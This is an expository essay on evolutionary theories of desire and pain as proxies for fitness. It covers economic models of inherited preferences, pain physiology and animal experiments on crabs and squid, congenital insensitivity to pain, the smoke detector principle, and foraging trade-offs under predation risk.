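In an invented example, the inherited estimate is 10 grams of fat with a variance of 1, and the bird's own estimate, from a mild autumn, is 5 grams with a variance of 4. Then L = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and k = 4. The bird with the inherited desire chooses (5 + 4 × 10) ÷ 5 = 9 grams, which is the best choice, while a bird that wants only fitness chooses 5 grams.

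Over many winters, with both estimates varying, the first bird loses an average of 0.8 units of fitness and the second loses 4. The gap is wider this winter because the two estimates are unusually far apart. The expected loss is 0.8 units for choosing 9 grams and 16.8 for choosing 5.

The first bird chooses 9 grams because it likes being near 10 grams, but it doesn't think this is best for its fitness. Judging by t alone, it would expect a loss of 20 from choosing 9 grams and only 4 from choosing 5. Its desire makes it act on information that it doesn't have as a belief.

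The arrangement would work less well if the bird reasoned about its own desires. Suppose it noticed its liking for 10 grams and inferred that this amount had suited its ancestors. It would raise its own estimate to 9, and the liking would then move its choice to (9 + 40) ÷ 5 = 9.8 grams. Its expected loss would rise from 0.8 to 1.44 because it had counted the same evidence twice. Samuelson and Swinkels exclude such inferences from their own model because they doubt that people made them systematically in the evolutionary past. But they recommend these inferences to people now, and suggest that someone who feels uneasy about a business deal should take the feeling as some evidence against it.

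The more precise the inherited information is, the stronger the desire should be. If L is close to 1, the desire should nearly override the individual's own estimate of fitness, and if L is 0 there should be no such desire. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall because the hiker meets so many of them, yet the hiker worries more about polar bears. People have hardly ever had a good reason to approach a large carnivore, but they often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave that decision mostly to their own judgement.

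The same model can be applied to copying others. Suppose a second bird, with its own t, watches how much fat the first one puts on. The first bird's choice already reflects the inherited information, so the second should stay close to it. With the variances above, the second bird does best by giving a weight of 5/6 to the first bird's choice and 1/6 to its own estimate. Without inherited information, the weights would be equal. Rayo and Robson connect this with Cook and Mineka's experiments, in which monkeys learned from other monkeys to fear snakes but not flowers. The comparison is loose, because the model is about how much of something to choose and the monkeys were learning what to fear.

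Rayo and Robson also prove that, beyond this example, a utility made of fitness plus a term that depends on the action and on s leads to the best choice under fairly general conditions. One condition is that each further unit of an action adds less fitness than the last. An individual that knows only t and wants only fitness will almost never make the best choice.

### What the models take for granted

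The inherited desire helps only if the past is a good guide to the present. Suppose the climate changes and the inherited figure of 10 grams is now wrong by a fixed amount. In the worked case, if that amount is more than about 2.2 grams, a bird that wants only fitness will do better on average than one with the desire. Rayo and Robson claim only that their mechanism gave the best choices in hunter-gatherer societies, and say it may not do so in modern conditions, which include contraception.

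They also assume that selection finds the best utility function, without modelling how. Samuelson and Swinkels offer some support for this step. In their model, small changes in how much an animal likes steak would each raise its fitness until the liking reached its best level, so no improbable leap is necessary. But they restrict the creature in another way, by making it use a single rule to turn everything it perceives into estimates. Without some such restriction their result disappears, because selection could give the creature correct beliefs instead.

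All three models leave out teaching, by which people can pass on some of what Rayo and Robson call s. Teaching should reduce the need for an inherited desire, but only where people have discovered the relevant facts. For example, Rayo and Robson mention that mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good. Nobody is born knowing that this compatibility matters to their children, and for most of history nobody could have taught it.

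Rayo and Robson acknowledge that two other designs would lead to the same choices. An individual could be born knowing s and want only offspring, or it could be an automaton with a reward attached in advance to the right action for every t it might observe. They consider both designs unrealistic for humans, but they allow that the use of desires, when more direct methods exist in principle, may have been "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of ancestry. Their model therefore shows that desires can make up for missing knowledge, but not that evolution had to use them.

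Vromen calls much of the reasoning in Robson's early papers sloppy. He objects that Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors faced anything like a repeated choice between two gambles, or that they ever competed with the rivals he imagines, creatures whose genes fix every choice. Vromen also doubts that the rule of thumb is as simple as it looks. An animal needs a good memory to keep a running total through a long trial while attending to everything else. An animal with a poor memory might repeat a choice that had just felt good enough and switch after one that hadn't, so it could go on switching for ever, even with the right utility function.

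Robson also argued that choosing by utility requires less information than inheriting preferences. An animal needs 100 numbers to rank 100 foods by utility, but it would need 4,950 separate preferences if it inherited one for each pair. Vromen answers that inherited behaviour need not work pair by pair, and that Robson overlooks the work a brain must do to compare utilities each time it chooses.

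Vromen thinks it more likely that people have many specialised mechanisms, each responding to its own kind of cue. He takes this view from evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides and from Gerd Gigerenzer's research on rules of thumb. On this view, the mechanisms mix beliefs and desires together, and there is no fixed utility function separate from a general ability to reason. He adds that an animal can choose as if it were maximising a utility function without having one inside it, since behaviour fixed entirely by genes can also fit that description.

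These objections count against the idea that people are rational maximisers with fixed tastes, although Vromen allows that Robson's conclusions may still be right. They weaken the case for proxies much less, because a specialised mechanism that responds to a cue also acts on a proxy, and with less reasoning than Robson's individual would need.

### Why satisfaction can fall short of what was expected

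A creature with evolved desires may also be wrong about how much it will enjoy satisfying them. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) begins with a finding by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, mainly because of the weather, but people who live in California are no happier than anyone else. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which a person gets afterwards.

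Robson and Samuelson argue that selection can favour a gap between the two if pleasure has a floor and a ceiling and an individual can't reliably tell apart two pleasures of nearly equal strength.

Suppose an animal can settle on a rich territory, worth about 100 units of fitness, or a poor one, worth about 50. What it does after settling adds or subtracts up to 5 units. If its pleasure rose evenly from the lowest possible total, 45, to the highest, 105, a later choice that mattered by 3 units would change its pleasure by only a twentieth of the full range, which it might not notice. If its feelings readjusted once it had settled on the rich territory, so that the full range of pleasure covered only totals from 95 to 105, the same choice would change its pleasure by three-tenths of the range, and the animal would make fewer mistakes.

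After this readjustment, though, an average life feels the same on either territory. An animal that foresaw this would have no reason to prefer the rich one. In Robson and Samuelson's model, animals that don't foresee the readjustment therefore have higher fitness than animals that do. They choose the rich territory because they mistakenly expect it to make them happier.

The model shows how selection could have produced this illusion, but doesn't establish whether it explains the finding about California. Some evidence supports the first of the two limits. Robson and Samuelson cite studies in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres fired faster as electrical stimulation increased, up to a point beyond which stronger stimulation made no difference.

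## How does pain stand in for the danger of injury?

Pain is a proxy for the fitness that an animal loses through injury. A fox with a torn foot may starve two weeks later because it can't hunt. When it is wounded, it feels pain but can't sense how likely it is to starve. The economists' models treat a motive as a term in a utility function, with much the same equations for a taste for fat as for a fear of snakes. There is more direct evidence about pain, because physiologists can trace it through the body and some people are born without it.

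### From the thorn to the healed foot

Suppose a woman gathering berries barefoot steps on a long thorn. Nociceptors in her sole start firing. These are nerve endings that respond to stimuli strong enough to damage tissue, or nearly so. The nervous system's detection of such stimuli is called nociception, and it can happen without any feeling. For example, a surgeon's knife sets off nociceptors in a patient under general anaesthetic.

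A withdrawal reflex then pulls the foot up. Its circuit runs through the spinal cord, so the leg usually starts to bend before the woman feels any pain. The reflex keeps the thorn from going deeper, but it can't pull the thorn out, because the movement needed depends on where the thorn is and what she is holding.

Next the woman's foot begins to hurt. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. The pain leads her to stop picking berries, sit down and look at her sole, but it doesn't force her to. If she had just disturbed a bear, she would run on the injured foot and deal with the thorn later.

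Like the child at the stove, she can easily tell what caused the pain, and she will watch for that kind of bush in future. In reinforcement learning terms, pain acts as a negative reward and the bush gets a low value, so she can avoid the next thorn.

Some learning of this kind needs no brain. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes rats with surgically severed spinal cords, whose hind-leg nerves had no contact with the brain. When a rat received a shock each time one leg straightened, it came to hold that leg bent for longer, which reduced the shocks. A spinal cord can therefore learn where to keep a leg, but it can't learn to recognise things that cause injury, such as a thorn bush.

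Over the following days the foot throbs, and even a light touch hurts. This heightened response after an injury is called sensitisation. Pain at this stage is useful because it keeps the woman from putting her weight on the foot before the wound has healed. It comes too late to prevent the wound and adds little to what she knows about thorns. Researchers call the brief pain of the thorn phasic and the lasting pain tonic.

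*Post-injury pain and behaviour* (Seymour, Crook and Chen, 2023) treats tonic pain as part of a control system. The brain can't directly observe how far a wound has healed, so it has to estimate this from nerve signals, the wound's appearance and prior expectations, and adjust behaviour to the estimate. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) turns this proposal into a mathematical model of someone deciding whether to do something strenuous.

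Applied to the woman, the model says that her foot is either injured or healed, and b is her estimate of the probability that it is injured. Strenuous activity is worth 100 if the foot has healed and −400 if it hasn't. Rest is worth 100 if the foot is injured and −100 if it has healed, because she could have been gathering food. The expected values are

activity: 100 × (1 − b) − 400 × b = 100 − 500b

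rest: −100 × (1 − b) + 100 × b = −100 + 200b

They are equal at b = 2/7, or about 29%, so if she had to decide at once, she should rest even if the foot had a 65% chance of being sound.

She can also test the foot first, by pressing it or standing on it. A test gives a noisy reading of the foot's condition, and it reduces her payoff by 4 if the foot is injured and by nothing if it has healed. At b = 50%, resting without a test has an expected value of 0. With the readings that Mahajan and colleagues assume, testing once and then deciding has an expected value of about 12, including the expected loss from the test. That would explain why people prod their bruises and try out a bad back even though it hurts.

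In this model, tonic pain is proportional to b, and the phasic pain of a test is proportional to the test's expected cost. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the utilities rather arbitrarily, and they have not yet fitted the model to data. They left out healing, so the foot's condition stays the same throughout an episode. The model is therefore a good argument that guarding and prodding a wound would be sensible, but it is not evidence that brains do anything like this calculation.

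### Why a reflex is not enough

An inherited rule could do much of this without pain, for example by making an animal limp for ten days after any foot wound. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, argue that if an animal's state always determines what it does next, nociception can trigger the right response and an unpleasant feeling would add nothing.

Other animals predict the results of several possible actions and choose the one with the best prospect. To compare a meal with a wound, they need a common measure of how good or bad each outcome is. An injury has to count for a lot on that measure without always taking priority. If the woman merely knew about the thorn in her foot, she might never remove it, but if the injury always came first, she would sit down to deal with it in front of the bear. On Farnsworth and Elwood's account, pain motivates an animal strongly, but a more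 urgent need can still outweigh it. They conclude that pain benefits only animals that choose among actions by anticipating the results. Mussels, which spend their adult lives fixed to a rock, may have no use for it.

This account of why animals need a motive to avoid injury is persuasive in outline, but the contrast Farnsworth and Elwood draw between free choice and an algorithm is harder to defend. In the mechanism they sketch, the state of an animal's internal model of itself alters its hormone levels, which raise or lower the thresholds for different actions. This is also an algorithm, although its results depend on what the animal has learned. To get from a motive to a feeling, they hold that an animal feels pain simply by being in the right state of such a model. Someone who rejects this philosophical position can still accept the rest of the argument, but can conclude only that these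 animals need a signal of injury that weighs heavily in their decisions.

Elwood had been testing the motivational part of the argument on hermit crabs since well before that paper. A hermit crab keeps its soft abdomen inside an empty snail shell and rarely leaves it without another to move into. Elwood and his colleague Appel induced crabs to move into shells with wires inside, then shocked them on the abdomen, starting at a low voltage and slowly increasing it. Some crabs had shells from a snail species they prefer, and others had shells from one they like less. If leaving the shell were a reflex, the kind of shell should make no difference.

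Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reports that crabs in the better shells held out until an average of 17.7 volts, while those in the worse shells left at about 15.0. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* adds that the crabs first flinched at the same voltage in both kinds of shell. This makes the result more convincing because it suggests that the decision to leave, unlike the flinch, was not a reflex.

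Magee and Elwood later repeated the procedure with the smell of a predator in the water. By the time the shocks reached 25 volts, 41% of these crabs had left their shells, compared with 80% of crabs that smelled a harmless animal and 95% of crabs in water with no added smell. But the groups did not differ in the voltage at which crabs left, which is a little odd if a crab balances one danger smoothly against the other.

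Ten weaker shocks, of 8 volts, drove far fewer crabs out of their shells, but those that stayed afterwards approached a new shell sooner than unshocked crabs did, probed it less before entering and were more likely to move in. Appel and Elwood found similar changes when they waited a day before offering the new shell, a delay far too long for a reflex to explain.

The effects of a shock also depend on where the animal receives it. Shore crabs tend to avoid a shelter where they have been shocked. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, found that crabs avoided it most when the shock had been strong and the light outside was dim. But crayfish and amphipods (small crustaceans) that are shocked in the open use dark shelters more afterwards. This improved the amphipods' survival when predatory fish were present.

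### Weighing without feeling

Elwood himself writes that none of this proves that crustaceans feel pain. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) examines why it might not. One reason is that nobody seems to have tested whether people need conscious feelings to make such trade-offs. The crabs' behaviour implies that their brains process the shock centrally, together with other information, but human brains do the same with much information that never becomes conscious.

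The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, will cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach the smell of food. It does so more readily if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or it hasn't eaten for a few hours. This is very similar to what the crabs do, yet in some of these decisions the essential circuit has only three neurons, two that each detect one of the chemicals and a third that adds up their signals. The neurobiologist Brembs attributes one such trade-off, between hunger and the danger of drying out, to a single inhibitory synapse.

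Brown and Birch reply that the mechanism behind the behaviour matters more than the behaviour itself. The worm responds directly to chemicals on either side, with no sign that it represents food or danger. A hermit crab judges a shell by its fit, weight and colour, uses memory as well as sight and touch, and takes account of which predators are around. They regard the crabs' trade-offs as some evidence of feeling, though far from conclusive. The worm's trade-offs, in their view, have none of the features that would make them evidence. This seems about right, although an animal could still make a more complicated trade-off without feeling anything. In a passage that *Consciousness at sea* discusses, *Metazoa*'s author Peter Godfrey-Smith argues more generally that even bacteria approach some things and withdraw from others, so there is no reason to think that every evaluation involves a feeling.

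Brown and Birch also raise a problem for the claim that pain helps an animal choose well. Pain makes people worse at simple tasks such as telling high tones from low ones. It also makes them take more risks and give too much weight to immediate relief. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would probably decide better by looking at a scan than while in agony. Pain may affect choices by crowding out other concerns, with worse pain crowding out more. An animal could then trade injury against food without ever comparing the two calmly. The crabs still show that how much weight an animal gives to injury can depend on what else is at stake.

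### People who feel no pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes three families in northern Pakistan in which some members had never felt pain, and traces the condition to mutations in SCN9A, a gene for part of a sodium channel that nociceptors need to send signals. According to HealthDay's *Rare gene mutation removes all ability to feel pain*, there were six patients, and the researchers' first case was a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on hot coals as street theatre. He died around his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house.

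*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl whose less dramatic injuries better show what pain does from day to day. At six months she bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. She wore the skin off her feet while learning to walk, and bit her tongue until it ulcerated. At four she broke a bone in her foot, but doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and nobody X-rayed the foot for weeks. By five she had stopped biting her fingers, because adults had taught her and reasoned with her, and because the sight of blood upset her.

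So knowledge can replace pain to some extent. But she needed years and other people's help to learn what most babies learn from a few bites, and no one could warn her about a fracture that nobody had noticed. Some of the damage also builds up too slowly for anyone to see. *Case Report* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient with SCN9A mutations and Charcot neuroarthropathy, a disease that breaks and dislocates bones and destroys joints. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes two littermates that had a variant of the same gene, did not react to painful stimuli, and suffered fractures and burns.

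Another inherited condition, caused by mutations in a different gene, NTRK1, leads to similar injuries but also prevents sweating and often comes with intellectual disability. Some children with this condition die of overheating because they can't sweat, and those deaths are not evidence about pain. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* says that accumulated injuries help shorten the lives of children who feel no pain, but its claim covers a group of conditions that includes the one without sweating, so it doesn't isolate the effect of lacking pain. The British girl sweated and regulated her temperature normally, so her case isolates that effect better.

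Even the SCN9A cases show only that people do badly without the whole pain system, not that the feeling itself protects them. The mutations interfere with the signal before it can produce a feeling, so they also remove the input that a reflex, an unfelt learning process or the sensitisation of a healing wound would need.

### Injured squid and hungry fish

*Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* describes an experiment in which squid had the last third of one arm cut off. For at least two days afterward, the squid jetted away and released ink more readily. They became more sensitive to touch all over their bodies, but their reaction to things they saw coming changed the most.

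In 2014 Robyn Crook and her colleagues published a test of whether this sensitisation benefits squid. They anaesthetised some squid during injury to prevent sensitisation, then put the injured squid with predatory fish. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* reports that wounded squid attracted more attacks. The sensitised ones began to flee while the fish were further away, and *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* reports that injured squid without sensitisation were more likely to be eaten. Farnsworth and Elwood describe the survival rate of the sensitised squid as almost double that of the others.

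Both groups had the same wound, so the comparison measures the effect of the heightened response, and survival is much closer to fitness than anything measured in the crab experiments. The comparison does not show whether the squid felt anything, and the result may not apply to all of the squid's relatives. When experimenters crushed an arm of the octopus *Abdopus aculeatus*, the arm became more sensitive near the wound, but the animal's defences in general hardly changed.

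### Why so many alarms are false

A squid that flees from fish at a greater distance must sometimes flee from fish that would have left it alone. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why selection would favour such mistakes. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because one that never did might also fail to go off in a fire.

Let p be the probability of danger, C_R the cost of responding and C_D the cost of the harm if the danger is real and there is no response. An animal that does nothing loses p × C_D on average. One that responds loses C_R, and nothing more if the response protects it completely. It should therefore respond whenever

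p > C_R ÷ C_D

In Nesse's example, running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equal to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile if the chance of a lion is above 1%.

The same figures can serve for the woman's foot. Say that a day's rest costs her 100 calories of food, and that walking on a serious injury costs 10,000. Over her life she feels 1,000 twinges. For 900 of them the chance of a serious injury is 0.1%, for 90 it is 2% and for 10 it is 50%. These are the expected results of four policies:

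| When she rests | Days of rest | Serious injuries she walks on | Total cost in calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 7.7 | 77,000 |
| When the chance is at least 50% | 10 | 2.7 | 28,000 |
| When the chance is above 1% | 100 | 0.9 | 19,000 |
| After every twinge | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

The third policy follows Nesse's rule and loses the least, although about 93 of its 100 days of rest turn out to be unnecessary. In Nesse's example, 99% of responses to noises right at the 1% threshold are false alarms. The share across all responses is lower than the 99% he states, because louder or closer noises are more likely to be lions.

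The threshold rises if the response is less effective. If resting prevented only half the harm, the woman should rest only when the chance of serious injury was above 2%. Better information also reduces false alarms without making her less safe, which is another reason to prod a sore foot before giving up a day's food.

Nesse concludes that if the body's defences are usually stronger than the situation requires, doctors can often suppress pain, fever or a cough safely. But doing so will occasionally cause great harm, as when a patient gets pneumonia after surgery because doctors suppressed the cough too much.

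### Pain that outlasts the injury

Doctors usually call pain chronic once it has lasted for more than three months. In some patients they can find no remaining damage to explain it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pain tracks damage. The smoke detector principle doesn't explain these cases well, because it depends on false alarms doing little harm. With the figures above, resting for 100 days does as much harm as the serious injury would, so a longer rest could not be worthwhile even if the injury were certain.

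Mahajan and colleagues suggest how a system that normally works well could keep someone resting after an injury has healed. In one set of simulations, the injury had healed but the simulated person started out unsure of this. When the penalty for testing the injured part was 4, the person tested it, got informative readings and correctly came to estimate that the injury had gone. When the penalty was 16, the person preferred to wait. Waiting also produces readings, but with the model's settings it takes 36 of them to learn as much as from one test. The person's estimate therefore hardly changed, and they were more likely to end up resting unnecessarily.

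In the model, testing for an injury hurts in proportion to the estimated chance of injury, so it can hurt even when nothing is wrong. Someone who avoids that pain never gets the evidence that would reduce it. Psychologists already had a fear-avoidance model of chronic pain, in which people who are afraid of moving develop weaker muscles and become more disabled. Mahajan and colleagues also explain why the belief in an injury persists. They found that a person who began with a greatly exaggerated estimate took longer to correct it, even when tests caused little pain.

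They think this may explain an odd finding about sciatica, a pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve. Patients who also have weak muscles at the start tend to recover better, although weakness is a worse symptom. Returning strength is hard to misread, so it may give these patients unusually clear evidence that they are healing. There could be other reasons for the difference.

Much chronic pain is probably a failure of a useful system, though chronic pain might also have a use. An animal that never fully recovers from a wound stays slow and could benefit from permanent caution. The review of pain and pathogens mentions that mice with a lasting pain condition avoided the smell of predators' urine more than other mice did. But avoiding a smell in a laboratory doesn't show that the mice would leave more descendants, and the argument doesn't explain well why a person whose back has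 healed would still be in too much pain to sleep or work.

If so, pain tracks the brain's estimate of how much protection the body needs, and tracks damage only indirectly. This version of the claim is easier to defend, perhaps too easy, since anyone can explain persistent pain by assuming that the estimate has stayed high. But the model makes a falsifiable prediction: patients who make informative movements that are not very painful should revise their beliefs about the injury and recover sooner than patients who avoid them. Mahajan and colleagues propose studying this in people with a torn knee ligament.

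### Does pain command or inform?

Some philosophers think pain provides information about the state of the body. *The value of consciousness* takes the related position that feelings such as pain probably helped animals learn and make decisions by indicating what was good or bad for them. Other philosophers, called imperativists, think pain is a command to protect the body. Their view fits the example of the throbbing foot quite well, because the woman already knows about the wound but still needs something to keep her weight off the foot.

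Both sides have to account for pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, often in or near a region called the insula. Patients say a pinprick hurts and can tell a sharp pain from a dull one, but they don't seem to mind. Some smile or laugh and hold out a hand for the next pinprick.

If pain is a report, these patients could receive it and be indifferent to it. But people do mind ordinary pain, so it must involve more than a report. If pain is a command, it is puzzling that patients can recognise it and feel no pull to obey. The philosopher Colin Klein, who defends the imperativist view, answers that they have lost the normal concern for their own bodies, so the command no longer has authority over them. His answer is consistent, but it means that the command alone does not explain why ordinary pain moves people to act.

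In the model of Mahajan and colleagues, tonic pain carries the estimate of injury and phasic pain penalizes each test. The researchers could vary how informative a test was without changing how much it hurt. Perhaps the philosophers are partly arguing about which of these two roles should be called pain. Either way, asymbolia is a better guide than SCN9A mutations to what the unpleasantness adds, since patients with asymbolia can still detect and describe the injury but lack a reason to pull their hand away.

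## How does an animal choose when its motives conflict?

The blackbird can find more worms on the lawn than in the hedge, but it is in more danger from cats there, so its hunger pushes it towards the lawn while its fear pushes it towards the hedge. To judge whether these motives serve the bird well, we first need to know which choice is best for its fitness.

### The risk of death per worm

In 1987 the ecologists Gilliam and Fraser proposed a simple rule for such cases. Křivan and Vrkoč restate its conditions in *Patch Choice under Predation Hazard* (2000). The animal can feed in several patches or stay in a completely safe refuge that has no food. It must collect a certain amount of food over a given period, and the best choice is the one that minimizes its risk of dying while it does so.

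Suppose that the bird needs F worms a day. A patch yields f worms an hour and carries a small risk of death, μ, for each hour spent there. The bird has to feed for F/f hours, so its risk for the day is approximately

μ × (F ÷ f) = F × (μ ÷ f)

F is the same wherever the bird feeds, so it should choose the patch with the lowest μ/f, the risk of death per worm. The energy that it burns while hiding is already part of F. In this invented example the bird needs 60 worms:

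| | Worms per hour | Deaths per million hours | Hours needed | Risk for the day, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 10 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Lawn with few cats | 30 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Lawn with many cats | 30 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

If there are few cats, the lawn is the safer way to get a day's food, although each hour there is more dangerous than an hour under the hedge, but if there are many, the hedge is safer. A bird that maximised worms per hour would go to the lawn in both cases, and one that minimised danger per hour would never go there.

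Gilliam and Fraser tested the rule on juvenile creek chub, a North American minnow, by varying the food and the danger in different patches. The fish switched between patches in a way that fitted the rule. Gotceitas writes in *Foraging and predator avoidance* that models that consider only the rate of energy gain often fail to predict where animals feed when the patches also differ in danger.

The rule assumes the bird has enough time. Suppose there are many cats, and frost keeps the ground too hard for feeding until four hours before dusk. The hedge has the lower risk per worm, but four hours there yield only 40 worms. The bird does best by spending three hours under the hedge and one on the lawn, at a risk of 14 in a million.

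Deadlines cause a similar problem for a version of the rule in which young animals minimise their risk of death per gram of growth. Ludwig and Rowe (1990) point out in *Life-History Strategies for Energy Gain and Predator Avoidance under Time Constraints* that this version assumes breeding continues indefinitely, whereas many animals breed in a particular season. They show that if the breeding date is fixed, the best habitat depends on the animal's weight and the time left.

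In one case, the safer habitat also has the lower risk per gram. A small animal should start there but later move to the more dangerous habitat, because otherwise it would be too light to breed well. By then its larger body gives it some protection from predators. In the other case, the dangerous habitat has the lower risk per gram, but an animal that has grown large should leave it anyway, because it can expect more offspring than a small one and so has more to lose by being eaten.

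### Why danger can't have a fixed price

An animal cannot rely on a fixed exchange rate between food and danger, always accepting a 1% risk of death for the same amount of food. The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston showed why by studying the case of a small bird that must store enough energy by dusk to survive a winter night.

Suppose the bird needs 10 grams of fat to survive the night and has one hour of daylight left. It can gain half a gram in safety under the hedge, or a full gram on the lawn with a 1% risk of death. A bird that already has 9.5 grams should choose the hedge, which gives it the half gram it needs. A bird with 9 grams should choose the lawn, where it has a 99% chance of living, because under the hedge it would gain too little and certainly starve overnight. Both birds would gain the same extra half gram on the lawn for the same extra risk, so a fixed exchange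 rate between fat and risk can't lead both to the right choice.

Křivan and Vrkoč give a more general formula. Let s be the bird's reserves, F(s) the number of offspring it can expect with those reserves, and F′(s) the number that one more gram would add. (This F is not the F worms above.) If a patch adds r grams an hour and carries a risk of μ, the bird's expected offspring change each hour by

F′(s) × r − F(s) × μ

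The first term is the benefit of the food and the second is the expected loss from being killed. The bird should prefer the lawn if the extra food there, multiplied by F′, exceeds the extra risk multiplied by F. The ratio F/F′ is therefore the number of grams of extra food needed to offset each unit of extra risk, and it usually changes with the bird's reserves.

In the simplest case, expected offspring are proportional to reserves, so F(s) = s and F′(s) = 1. Suppose the lawn offers an extra 0.1 grams an hour for an extra 1% risk, a figure far too high for a real lawn but easy to calculate with. A bird with 5 grams gains 0.1 and loses 0.05, so it should go. A bird with 20 grams also gains 0.1 but loses 0.2, so it should stay under the hedge. The two places are equally good for a bird with 10 grams.

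Křivan and Vrkoč call this rule myopic because a bird following it considers only the next moment. If the hedge also had some food, a bird planning for a fixed date would take into account the food it could still collect there safely, and would spend less time on the lawn than a myopic bird.

If the bird's only alternative to the lawn is a refuge without food, it should feed until it reaches the threshold, hide until it drops below the threshold, and then go out again. Its weight would stay roughly constant. This would look like homeostasis (keeping bodily quantities such as temperature and energy within the range that life requires), but the bird would not need a stored target weight.

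The share of time the bird spends on the lawn in the long run therefore depends on how fast it gains and loses weight. If it loses 0.05 grams an hour in the refuge and gains 0.2 on the lawn, it will spend 20% of its time on the lawn. If richer ground lets it gain 0.45 grams an hour, it will spend only 10% of its time there. More cats would make it hide at a lower weight, but would not change these percentages.

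Křivan and Vrkoč compare this prediction with an experiment by Fraser and Huntingford, in which the refuge had no food and changing the amount of food in the dangerous patch did not affect how long animals stayed there. They count this as rough agreement, which seems generous because their model predicts a decrease. They also admit that real animals don't switch as abruptly as the model requires.

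A bird can get much of the benefit without calculating F or F′. Hunger that grows as reserves fall will make it accept more danger when it is thin, and fear that grows with signs of a cat will make it more cautious when the risk is higher. *The influence of hunger, shoal size and predator presence on foraging* reports similar behaviour in bluntnose minnows deprived of food for 5, 24 or 72 hours. Hungrier fish started feeding sooner, and fish started later and fed more slowly when a predator was present.

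Animals with more food are sometimes bolder, though. When Nevai and colleagues (2007) added food to the hoards of gray jays, the birds tended to become more willing to face danger for a better reward. This could still be the best choice if further food increased a jay's expected offspring by a larger percentage when its hoard was already large. The formula is consistent with either result, so an experimenter needs to know how fitness depends on reserves before using it to predict which animals will be bold.

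### Pleasure as a common currency

Researchers use "common currency" in two senses. In behavioural ecology, as *Modelling and interpreting fish bioenergetics* explains, it means the scale on which a biologist combines food and danger, roughly the resources available for reproduction multiplied by the chance of surviving to use them. That scale is fitness, and the animal need not represent it. In the other sense, it means something inside the animal that lets it compare different needs.

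The physiologist Michel Cabanac thinks pleasure is a common currency in this second sense. In *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), he points out that physiologists had studied temperature, hunger and thirst but had no common measure of how strongly each motivates an animal. He proposes that an animal that is both cold and hungry decides which need to deal with first by comparing the pleasure and displeasure each course of action would bring.

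Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) describes one of Cabanac's experiments. He asked people to rate how much they enjoyed a video game. Separately, they sat in a room as he cooled it and rated how unpleasant the cold became. He then let them play the game as the room got colder. By his account, they always stopped as soon as their rating for the cold exceeded their rating for the game. He had earlier studied a conflict between other motives in *Money versus Pain* (1986), for which he paid ten healthy men to endure pain.

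The game experiment is better evidence than a trade-off alone, because people gave the two ratings separately and the ratings together predicted when they would stop. But people can rate almost anything when an experimenter asks, so the ratings don't show that their brains use such numbers when nobody asks. Cabanac's conclusion that pleasure determines every decision people make goes well beyond the evidence. His theory also treats choice as a measure of pleasure. If an experimenter infers an animal's pleasure from what it chooses, the finding that it chooses the greater pleasure is true by definition.

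### Why an animal's preferences might not be consistent

In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2018) agrees that a common scale would be useful. He defines preferences as internal states, not necessarily conscious, that represent how valuable the available actions or outcomes are. An animal's actions have many kinds of advantages and disadvantages, and preferences let it compare them and use its body efficiently. Calories could not serve as the scale, because an animal is sometimes shorter of water or time than of calories.

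An animal that always drank before eating, however slight its thirst, would give up large meals for a few drops of water. A fixed order of needs does work in some cases, though. Certain sea slugs eat almost anything, including their own eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that suppresses eating, so they don't have to represent their eggs as bad food.

Spurrett also thinks that no organism has fully consistent preferences covering everything it does, for three main reasons. First, nerve cells tend to encode quantities relative to a changing baseline, so adding a poor third option can make the difference between two better ones seem smaller. Second, comparing everything takes time, so an animal may flee once danger passes a threshold, without comparing flight with all its other options. Third, brains evaluate things in many places at once, and these evaluations can disagree.

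He accepts that very hungry animals often take risks that well-fed ones avoid, but denies that this shows they have a single system of preferences. Suppose hunger raises the level of fear at which a blackbird leaves the lawn. The bird will then accept more danger when it needs food, but this adjustment gives it no way to compare hunger or fear with thirst or the urge to mate. The hermit crabs that endured stronger shocks before leaving a good shell could likewise have used a mechanism that only adjusted their response to shocks according to the quality of the shell.

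Some evidence from brains supports this view. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. It compares the striatum, another region deep in the brain, to a parliament that decides between conflicting goals. The article is a short commentary on other people's research. Separate circuits could also detect each need and still send their signals to a later stage that compares them on a common scale.

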